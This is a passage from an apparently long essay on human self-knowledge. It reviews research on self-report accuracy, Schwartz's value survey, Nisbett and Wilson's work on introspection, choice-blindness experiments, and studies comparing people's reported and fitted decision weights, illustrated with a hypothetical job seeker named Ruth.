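Laboratory tasks are short and artificial, and people may act more reliably in them because someone is watching. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl instead used small audio recorders to sample what people did over four days. People's ratings of themselves predicted their daily behaviour about as accurately as ratings by close friends and relatives did. Each set of ratings often improved the prediction made from the other, which suggests that friends and relatives know things about a person that the person doesn't, and vice versa.

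*Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* used the same kind of recorder to test whether people notice changes in their own behaviour. For a week, 248 people rated their current behaviour four times a day, and observers rated recordings made around the same times. People could tell when they were being more extraverted or conscientious than usual. The evidence was weaker for agreeableness, so people may not realise when they are being rude.

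In two samples, psychologists compared people's ratings of themselves with descriptions by others who knew them. One general rating matched those descriptions better than an average of many momentary ratings did, and adding the average did not improve the prediction. Another team found the same in five more studies with a total of 806 people. The average might seem a better measure if people know roughly how they are behaving at the time, because Ruth would not have to sum up years of her life.

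Friends' descriptions are general opinions too, as they are with well-being, so the result doesn't prove that general ratings are closer to behaviour. In one of the five studies, peers made the momentary ratings, and the average of those ratings did improve the prediction. That suggests much of the problem lies in who gives the ratings. If Ruth thinks too well of herself, averaging her ratings won't remove that bias, just as it doesn't with reports of feelings.

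Shchebetenko adds that "I was reliable today" is itself an opinion about one's behaviour, so even a hundred such answers are only opinions, and a researcher who wanted to measure the behaviour would have to record whether Ruth turned up on time. Trait questionnaires and averaged momentary ratings are also not interchangeable. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* found correlations of 0.39 to 0.64 between them.

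### Traits and life outcomes

Psychologists have reported links between Big Five questionnaire scores and outcomes such as divorce, career success and crime. Christopher Soto tested 78 of these links again in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), after registering his methods and predictions in advance. Half of his tests had more than about 1,500 participants. He found that 87% of the links were statistically significant in the expected direction, and that the links were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies. They have replicated far better than the ease-of-retrieval effect.

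The same people reported both their traits and their outcomes in online surveys at a single time, so a wish to look good could have affected both and inflated the correlations. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* says the links tended to be stronger when the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report. The evidence that observers' ratings predict job performance is stronger in this respect, because workers don't rate themselves. A survey at one time also can't show whether conscientious people succeed or successful people come to see themselves as conscientious.

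### What people say they value

Ruth could be reliable without caring about reliability, or care about it and still often let people down. In value questionnaires, people report how much they care about such things. Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, designed the most widely used ones. In his 1992 survey, people rate a list of values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Honesty and being responsible (described in the survey as being dependable and reliable) both count towards a value he calls benevolence.

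Schwartz distinguishes ten such values and arranges them in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so a person who cares a great deal about power tends to care less about universalism.

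Researchers usually score the survey by subtracting each person's average rating from her rating of each value:

priority = rating of this value − average rating of all values

If Ruth gives benevolence a 6 and her average rating is 4, her priority score is +2. A neighbour who gives it 6.5 but averages 6 scores only +0.5, even though his rating was higher. Subtracting the average removes the effect of a habit of using high numbers for everything. But the resulting scores only rank values within one person, so Ruth's +2 doesn't show whether she cares about benevolence more than he does in absolute terms.

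The subtraction also creates some of the conflict between values. When ten scores must add up to zero, one can rise only if others fall. If they all vary equally across people, their average correlation must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if people feel no conflict between the values. This can't produce the circle, because it doesn't make neighbouring values correlate more positively than opposite ones. But the circle might partly reflect the meanings of words. Shchebetenko makes this argument about personality questionnaires, whose items may form an orderly pattern because respondents know which descriptions go together. Likewise, anyone who understands "obedient" and "respect for tradition" would expect the same people to endorse both.

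People's value priorities are fairly stable. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed adults in New Zealand for three years and found that most kept much the same position relative to others. This stability rules out the idea that people invent their priorities afresh for each survey, but they could still be repeating a settled opinion of themselves that has little to do with how they live.

To test that, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared values with behaviour in 2003. For each of the ten values, they chose everyday actions that mainly expressed it, then asked people how often they did them. In some of the studies, people's partners or peers also reported on their behaviour. The link between valuing something and acting accordingly was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

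Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken the link between some values and behaviour. Most people help their friends and keep appointments because others expect it, so a woman who cares little about benevolence may behave much like one who cares a lot. Nobody expects her to go skydiving, so if she does, it is probably because she wants to. Nearly everyone also tends to rate benevolence highly, and a measure on which people barely differ cannot predict differences in what they do. Honesty and reliability are values of this kind, so Ruth's behaviour would be a poor check on her ratings of them, because she could keep every promise without valuing reliability much.

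### A defence of self-report

Many psychologists would count the gaps between ratings and behaviour against the ratings, which Haeffel and Howard argue is a prejudice. They looked at how 24 textbooks explain what makes a measure valid. Fifteen gave a concrete example, and all fifteen tested a self-report against some other standard.

Haeffel and Howard argue that a low correlation between a questionnaire and a behavioural test could just as easily result from problems with the test, which may be the noisier measure. To find out which measure is worse, a researcher needs several others, such as an expert's rating, a role play, an observation in real life and a report from someone close to the person. She can combine these into an index and check whether the questionnaire or the behavioural test agrees with it better. They say that dozens of studies have done this and that the questionnaire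 almost always agreed better.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses questionnaires because their results differ from those of a single laboratory task. But the argument depends on the index, and a report from someone close to Ruth may repeat what Ruth has told her. Howard also wrote or co-wrote all five studies that the article cites for the claim. The later work comparing self-ratings with acquaintances' ratings is less favourable to self-ratings, at least for intelligence and performance at work.

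Haeffel and Howard accept that people are bad at reporting the mental processes behind their behaviour, but think that people can report the results of those processes, such as moods, attitudes, beliefs and plans. They recommend questions that require little insight. On this view, people can more accurately say what they would think if a friend cancelled dinner than whether their worth depends on what others think of them. By that standard, "I am someone who is reliable" is hard to answer accurately, since people have to judge their whole character. Yet general ratings of this kind agreed with acquaintances' descriptions better than averaged reports from particular moments did, so it isn't clear that specific questions are always more accurate.

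Their last argument is that a false answer can still be useful. A patient may be wrong about how much support she gets from her friends, but her answer can help her therapist if it predicts whether she will recover. Haeffel and Howard warn that researchers should not use the same answers to test theories about support. The warning also applies to Ruth. An employer could find that people who call themselves reliable stay longer in their jobs, and still not know whether they value reliability, are reliable out of habit, or just like to think of themselves that way.

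## Can people say what caused their behaviour?

Ruth changed jobs three years ago, and the interviewer asks her why. She answers without hesitation that she liked the people she met and that the firm seemed honest. Her answer is a claim about cause and effect, unlike her rating of how much honesty matters to her. It is true only if she would have been less likely to take the job if she had liked the people less or the firm had seemed less honest, and she has never seen what she would have done in those cases.

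In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no introspective access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. For example, people can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they did it, they can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson think people know as little about how they chose their jobs, but don't realise it because a sensible explanation is so easy to find.

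They accept that people know many things about themselves that onlookers don't, such as what has happened to them and what they are paying attention to. They also accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than onlookers do. Their argument therefore casts doubt on Ruth's explanation of why she took her job, but not on her report that she likes it.

### Causes that are plausible and easy to think of

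On this account, Ruth explains her choice much as she would explain a stranger's. She thinks of possible causes and judges whether they are the kind of thing that leads people to take jobs. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people. They suspect he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

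People can judge how plausible a cause is only if it comes to mind, so availability matters too. This argument concerns which causes people think of, so it doesn't depend on the ease-of-retrieval effect. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and remember, seems plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up to Ruth, hits her and walks away, she will correctly explain why she dislikes him. But she could get this right by applying a common theory that happens to fit, without having observed her dislike forming.

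It also implies that people will overlook certain causes. One is the order in which they saw things, because order seems an absurd reason for liking something. Another is something that didn't happen, such as a colleague's failure to smile. It implies, too, that people will look for big causes of big effects. Insomniacs interviewed by Nisbett and a colleague blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours. Delay should make these errors worse, because people forget the details and fall back on stock explanations.

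### Cords, detergent and stockings

In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

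Maier then asked people how they had thought of the solution. Some said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even when pressed, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and those who did may only have guessed. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and they all credited it and denied that the moving cord had helped.

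Nisbett and Wilson's own studies used more ordinary judgements. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Across eight target words, such as the brand name Tide, memorising the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the target, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

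In the best-known study, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had influenced them, virtually everyone said it hadn't.

People also named causes that had no measurable effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

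Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong. They add that they were no better at predicting what would have an effect than the participants were at reporting what had one.

### The same reasons from people who weren't there

If people explain themselves by general theories, others who hold the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, which were whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as academically excellent, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. The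 researchers compared these reports with the actual effects:

actual effect of a detail = average rating with the detail − average rating without it

Onlookers never saw the file. They answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with onlookers' predictions |
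|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence but apparently very inaccurate about the rest. Onlookers gave much the same answers and were just as accurate about intelligence (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this. Nearly everyone believes, correctly, that good academic results make a person seem intelligent, but few people suspect that they rate others more favourably when they expect to meet them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that researchers should test awareness by comparing people's answers with those of onlookers.

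Each correlation in the table is based on five points, one for each detail. If we treat these as a sample of all the details that might have mattered, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to 0.91. The study is therefore better evidence that readers and onlookers agreed for all four qualities than that the readers' reports were worthless.

### Evidence from interviews and letters

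The job-applicant study was an unpublished manuscript when Nisbett and Wilson described it, but a journal published it later that year. Their other evidence included unpublished interviews from a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, in which people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had swallowed a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as the others, and the researchers thought this was because they blamed the pill for symptoms of fear. Afterwards, only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had thought anything like this. One typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks.

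Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to two leading researchers, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, who replied that their participants had hardly ever described the reasoning that the researchers thought had produced their behaviour. In other experiments, researchers had measured both what people did and what they said they felt, but had not reported the correlation between the two. Nisbett and Wilson took the omission as a sign that there was no correlation. When they asked for the figures, only three researchers still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

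Participants who deny an influence are wrong only if the influence was real, so the argument depends on the original experiments being sound. The pill experiment used the same idea as the experiments on mood and the weather, whose effects were much smaller in larger samples.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, judged Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete. They also argued that the pair's own data did not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what a researcher expects. For example, a student asked how the description of the crib affected her may assume that it must have had some effect. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded this possibility, and also that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

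### Could the shoppers have noticed?

Each shopper saw the stockings in a single arrangement, so only the researchers could compare many people's choices and discover that position mattered. Even they found this by accident, while trying to study the effect of smell. Critics think it unreasonable to expect a shopper to report this influence. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that if introspection gave access to causes, shoppers could detect the influence without an experiment.

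In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) object that the researchers asked about the wrong cause. They say that to test awareness fairly, researchers should ask only about information relevant to the decision, ask during it or soon afterwards, and give people the same cues when they report as when they chose. Researchers should also rule out anything that affects only the report, such as a wish to please.

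Newell and Shanks think the stockings study fails the first condition. Shoppers looked along the row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new one when it seems no worse, she will choose the last of four identical pairs. She has chosen by quality, so she is right to say so and to deny that she chose by position. They compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that woman's choice.

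This account is reasonable, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they compared the pairs in this way. Also, anyone who followed the rule exactly would have picked the pair on the far right, and some people picked the others. Even if the account is correct, a shopper who said that the last pair was better made knew what she was judging by, but she was mistaken about the stockings and didn't know what had made them seem better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly distinguishes introspecting a decision as one makes it from knowing its psychological causes, and argues that the stockings study has been wrongly taken as a test of the first.

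### Averages and individuals

A difference between two groups shows that something influenced somebody, but not whom. A reader commenting on Yvain's *the limits of introspection*, a blog post that summarises the 1977 paper, applied this to the pill experiment. The average could have come from a large effect on only the three people who mentioned the pill, in which case all twelve reports would have been correct.

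The word pairs raise the same problem. Of every 100 students who had learned a pair, about 20 gave the target word, but about 10 would have given it anyway. A student who said "Tide" because her mother used it might have been one of those 10. Nisbett and Wilson tried to deal with this by calculating a ratio for each target:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / estimated number of students influenced

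The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably affected, so if the estimate was right, many of them were wrong. But the pairs influenced at most about eight of the 81 students per target on average, so small chance differences could change the ratios a lot. Even a ratio of 100% would not show that the students who reported an influence were the ones affected.

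Comparing averages can also miss what a person knows about herself. Suppose Ruth had read the job applicant's file and liked the woman more for spilling her coffee, because Ruth had once done the same at an interview. Suppose also that most readers liked the applicant less for it, as an onlooker would predict. The onlooker would match the average reader but be wrong about Ruth, and a comparison of averages would not reveal the error. Critics who reanalysed the study's data concluded that the data showed clear evidence of access to mental processes. Newell and Shanks also cite three later studies in which people did better than onlookers at saying what caused their behaviour.

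These results are evidence against the claim that people never know more than onlookers about why they respond as they do. They don't show where the extra knowledge comes from. Someone may remember that she always dislikes being slapped on the back, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson allowed for. The psychologist Peter White, who reviewed the debate in the late 1980s, thought the accuracy of a report could not show how much introspection had gone into it. After that, research of this kind largely stopped.

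### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that it matters what researchers ask people to report, and when. A person who thinks aloud says what is on her mind as she works, and needs no theory about herself to do so. If she is multiplying 17 by 6, she might say "ten sixes, sixty, seven sixes, forty-two, a hundred and two". If a researcher asks her later why she split the 17, she has to remember what she did and then work out a reason for it. Ericsson and Simon thought that the first kind of report could be good evidence of how people solve problems, and that the second was prone to the guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson described.

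When researchers later compared such methods, people who reported their thoughts afterwards forgot or invented a substantial amount on every task. But forgetting is a weak explanation for Nisbett and Wilson's results, because they usually asked their questions within minutes or even seconds, while people still remembered the stockings or the word pairs.

It is a better explanation over longer periods, when people can forget the opinion they are trying to explain. In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students gave their opinions on thirty issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student whom the researchers had given arguments against the group's view. After the discussion, most of those who had supported busing opposed it. The researchers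 then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing all along. No student said that the discussion had changed his or her position, and people can't explain a change of mind that they don't know about.

Thinking aloud would help with forgetting, but people can voice only what they are attending to. Maier's professor could have mentioned the monkeys as he pictured them, but he could not have said what made him picture them if he hadn't connected the idea with the moving cord. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had not tested whether people would do better if someone interrupted them during a decision or coached them in introspection.

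### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In all of these studies, the reasons people gave could have been at least partly true. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found a way to collect reasons that could not have been the reasons for the original choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each person made 15 choices. After six of them, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three of those six times, the experimenter used a conjuror's double-card trick to hand over the rejected photograph.

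*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) describes the results in detail. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, or 26% including those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Anyone who catches one swap will look out for the next, so the researchers also counted only the trials up to each person's first detection, which lowered the total to about 20%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose (36% before this correction). Making the two faces less alike did not raise the rate. Johansson and his colleagues called the failure to notice choice blindness.

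Most people then explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes that some mentioned features that only the face they had turned down had, which could not have been why they chose the other one. Others mentioned features that the face in their hand didn't have, so they may have been remembering the one they had chosen.

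*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared how another 80 people explained real and swapped choices. They detected 27.5% of the swaps. One person, explaining the choice of a swapped face, said the woman looked kind and "reminds me of a friend". The researchers found very few differences in wording between 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of undetected swaps. In the earlier experiment, raters had found the two kinds of explanation equally emotional, specific and certain.

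A confabulation is an explanation that someone invents and sincerely believes. Even if confabulated reasons sound just like ordinary ones, that is only weak evidence that ordinary reasons are confabulated too. People talking about a face mention eyes, hair and smiles whether they are remembering or improvising, because there is little else to mention. Participants were also holding a photograph when they were asked, so some may have just described what was attractive about it.

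### Reversed moral opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same approach with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

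Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. This revealed the same statements with their meaning reversed, so "forbidden" had become "permitted", next to the person's own unchanged ratings. The experimenter then asked people to read out and discuss three answers, two of which the swap had reversed.

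People corrected slightly under half of the reversals or said afterwards that they had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of people accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the discussions and estimated what position each person was defending. For undetected reversals, the raters' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed rating, so people who had held a strong view generally argued strongly for its opposite.

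People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, though they still missed 31% when the reversed rating was a 1 or a 9. Politically active people did better on the current controversies than on the general principles. People who said they had strong moral views in general did no better than others.

Many participants may have reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence. They saw ratings in their own handwriting, heard the experimenter say "so you do agree that…", and had no reason to suspect a trick. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected only 12% of the changes in a paper version of such a survey about politics, but 41% in a second experiment whose procedure was less like a magic trick. The two experiments differed in several ways, but one suggested explanation is that people in the second found it easier to believe that something had gone wrong. People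 who accept the altered answers may be using self-interpretation, with the questionnaire as their evidence.

Some participants may also have sensed a mismatch without reporting it. In an Argentine choice-blindness experiment on politics, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, report signs of covert detection in behaviour and pupil size. If so, people retain some trace of their original choice but don't use it when they explain themselves.

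People may instead change their minds when they see the altered answer, and give honest reasons for the new view. Whether that makes them wrong about their attitudes depends partly on how we define an attitude. They are still wrong about the past if they say these were their reasons a few minutes earlier.

### Guided questioning

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people missed the swaps because nobody had helped them remember how they chose. They repeated the experiment with faces and let people take as long as they liked. For two of each person's three swapped choices, they handed over the photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original experiment, and got similar results. For the third, they handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the person before letting them look at it.

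The interviewer first asked people what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling when the choice began, to help them recall the moment. When people started justifying their choice or talking about their tastes in general, the interviewer led them back to what they had done on that occasion. After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right help. The interviews clearly made people much better at detecting the swap. But the interviewed people had also spent several minutes recalling the face they chose before they saw the wrong one, whereas in the usual procedure people saw the wrong one immediately. Anyone who has just described a woman's dark hair is likely to notice that the woman in the photograph is blonde. To detect the swap, people had to remember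 which face they chose, which they could do without knowing what made them choose it. To test whether the reasons they gave were accurate, a researcher would need an independent way to find out what influenced each person's choice.

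## Do people know how much weight they give to what they care about?

Ruth said she changed jobs because she liked the people and the firm seemed honest. Nobody can check from a single decision whether those were her reasons. But if she chose between a hundred pairs of job offers, a researcher could use her choices to estimate how much weight she gave to the firm's honesty, pay and travelling time, and compare those estimates with the weights she says she gave.

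### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose the researcher scores each job on the employer's honesty, the pay and the ease of the journey, from 0 for the worst level in the study to 1 for the best. Offer A scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and offer B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Ruth's choices fit weights of 0.7 for honesty, 0.2 for pay and 0.1 for the journey, but she says her weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

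With the fitted weights, offer A is worth

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.64

and offer B is worth 0.53, so Ruth should take A. With her reported weights, A is worth 0.53 and B is worth 0.62, so she should take B.

People don't always take the option they value more, so researchers use a model of choice that turns the difference in value into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (value of A − value of B)))

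Here c is how consistently a person chooses the better option. If c is 10, the probability that Ruth takes A is 0.75 under the fitted weights and 0.29 under the reported ones. Taking A would therefore be only weak evidence for the fitted weights, which is why such studies usually need many choices. The researcher multiplies the probabilities of all her choices and looks for the weights and the value of c that make the whole series most probable.

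In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome. Weights fitted to Ruth's choices are the best in this sense. They describe a pattern in her choices, and nobody has observed her applying them.

The weights also depend on the options. If every job in the study paid between £30,000 and £31,000, pay would hardly affect Ruth's choices and would get a low weight. She could truthfully say that pay matters a lot to her and still be wrong about the weight she gave it in the study.

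Ruth may not use a weighted sum at all. The table shows how three simpler rules would apply to the same offers.

| Rule | Offer A | Offer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all three scores, using the fitted weights | 0.64 | 0.53 | A |
| Look only at honesty | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| Count all three attributes equally | 1.3 | 2.1 | B |
| Note which offer is better on each attribute, and add up the weights of those attributes | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |

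Three of the rules lead to the same choice here, so the researcher needs other pairs of offers to tell them apart.

### Two ways to score a report

Ruth's fitted weights (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) and reported weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) correlate at about 0.98. The correlation is high because she put the attributes in the right order, and making the weights too equal barely lowers it. But she understated the weight of her top priority by 0.2, which was enough for her reported weights to predict the wrong choice between the two offers.

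The average error does reflect this mistake, at (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.13, but it can make a bad report look good when there are many attributes. Suppose a study has nine, and Ruth goes entirely by honesty but says she went entirely by pay. She is wrong by 1 about each of these and right that she ignored the other seven. Her average error is only 2/9, or about 0.22, even though she has misidentified what decided her choices. The correlation is about −0.13, which does show the mistake.

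### Early studies and the weighted sum

Around 1970, psychologists began comparing the weights people reported with weights estimated from their judgements. People judged a series of cases, sometimes more than a hundred, and then said how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. The researchers estimated the actual weights by regression, which finds the weighted sum closest to a person's judgements. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overstated the weight they gave to minor considerations and understated the weight they gave to the few major ones, much as Ruth does. Studies over the next two decades had mixed results, but most found that people knew their own weights less accurately than recent work suggests.

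Morris and colleagues object that these studies assumed everyone used a weighted sum. Suppose Ruth rejects any employer she thinks dishonest and then takes the best-paid job that remains. She could describe this rule perfectly, but no single weight for honesty captures it. A regression would still produce a weight, and its size would depend on how many dishonest employers the researcher had included. If Ruth's report didn't match that weight, the researcher would wrongly conclude that she didn't know how she chose.

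*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 study, supports part of this objection. It used people's reported weights to predict their judgements, and compared the predictions with those from regression. The predictions agreed closely for people who described using something close to a weighted sum, but much less closely for people who said that the importance of one piece of information depended on another.

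The early studies also mostly tested small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences for them.

### How accurate could anyone appear?

Measurement error also lowers these correlations, because researchers can only estimate the weights a person used. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*.

In their first study, 239 people chose 14 times among three homes described by six attributes, such as size, mortgage and travel time to work. They then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much they thought each had influenced them. The researchers used the whole group's choices to help estimate each person's weights, so they could ask each person for only a few choices. The weights people reported correlated at about 0.54 with the weights estimated from their choices. In a second study,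 825 people chose among homes, jobs, romantic partners or colleges, and the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. In a third study, on pop songs, the correlation was 0.39.

These numbers are better than they look, because even perfect self-knowledge would produce correlations well below 1. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights that the real participants had reported. The simulated people's reported and fitted weights correlated at only 0.59 to 0.65. The real participants' correlations were significantly lower only for choices of homes.

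The two groups differed more clearly on another measure. The real participants' reported weights implied a different choice from their fitted weights in 14% to 17% of cases, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated participants. So people did make mistakes about their weights, but far fewer than a correlation of 0.5 would suggest.

The 239 people who chose homes made new choices a day or two later. Weights fitted to the first day's choices correctly predicted 84% of the new ones, and the weights people had reported on the first day predicted 82%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. If Ruth were like them, her own account of her priorities would predict her choices tomorrow almost as well as a statistical analysis of her choices today. The comparison makes the reports look slightly better than they are, because both predictions used people's choices to work out which sizes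 or travelling times they preferred. Somewhat inaccurate weights will also often predict the right home, since one home may be better on most of the things a person cares about.

### A hundred homes or films

Morris and colleagues let people use different rules, and tested whether people knew which rule they had used and what weights they had given. In three of their five studies, American adults made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table by nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, scored on qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

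People had to wait seven seconds before making each choice, so that they would read the table. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of the three simpler rules in the table above and rated how well each described their own choices.

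The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the weighted sum, and the others used the simpler rules alone or in combination. Flexible models can fit almost any series of choices, so the researchers penalised the more flexible ones. They tested the procedure on simulated people whose rules and weights they knew. It identified the right rules for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

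Only 40% of the real participants used a weighted sum, which supports the objection to the early studies. The table shows how accurately people described their choices.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
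| Average error, for weights from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes based their choices on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Such a person gets a correlation of 1 for naming that attribute and about −0.13 for naming another. Judging from the averages in the first study, nearly nine in ten of them named the right one. This is self-knowledge, but of an easy kind, so the correlations for everyone else are more informative, and those were only slightly lower.

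People who use several attributes might also score well just by knowing which ones they ignored. Morris and colleagues tested this by leaving out the attributes to which people had given almost no weight, and the correlations barely changed (0.75, 0.80 and 0.51). When they used only each person's three most important attributes, the correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. The drop for films suggests that some of people's accuracy about films came from knowing what didn't matter to them.

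The small average errors are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. In the film study, the average error was 0.21, and someone who used only one attribute and named the wrong one would have an error of 0.22. Most people choosing films used several attributes, so they were not making that mistake, but the correlations are a better guide to how well they knew their own weights.

People were less accurate about their method. They did better than guessing, which would have been right one time in six, but more than half got at least one of the three rules wrong. Someone might know that she cared most about size and a little about the kitchen, but not whether she had considered how much bigger one home was or just which was bigger.

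The correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 are much higher than the 0.54 that Cash and Oppenheimer found, but the two teams calculated them differently. Morris and colleagues compared each person's reported and fitted weights across nine attributes. People could score fairly well if they cared about the same things as most others and knew what those things were. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight really did. Knowing what most people care about doesn't help on this test, so it is the stricter test of whether people know how they differ from others.

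### Strangers who watched the choices

The comparison with strangers also accounts for common knowledge, because the strangers share it. Morris and colleagues matched 212 strangers with participants from the first study of homes, and another 209 with participants from the film study. These observers saw the same tables, waited the same seven seconds, and then clicked on whatever the participant had chosen. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

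The participants still did better than the observers. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for the participants and about 0.63 for the observers. For films, it was 0.57 and about 0.32. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the whole method correctly, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.031 for homes and 0.033 for films).

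An observer could therefore work out much of how someone chose a home, but much less of how someone chose a film. Morris and colleagues think the participants' advantage most plausibly came from introspection. They acknowledge that participants could instead have relied on memories of earlier choices or, like the woman in Manhattan, on beliefs about themselves.

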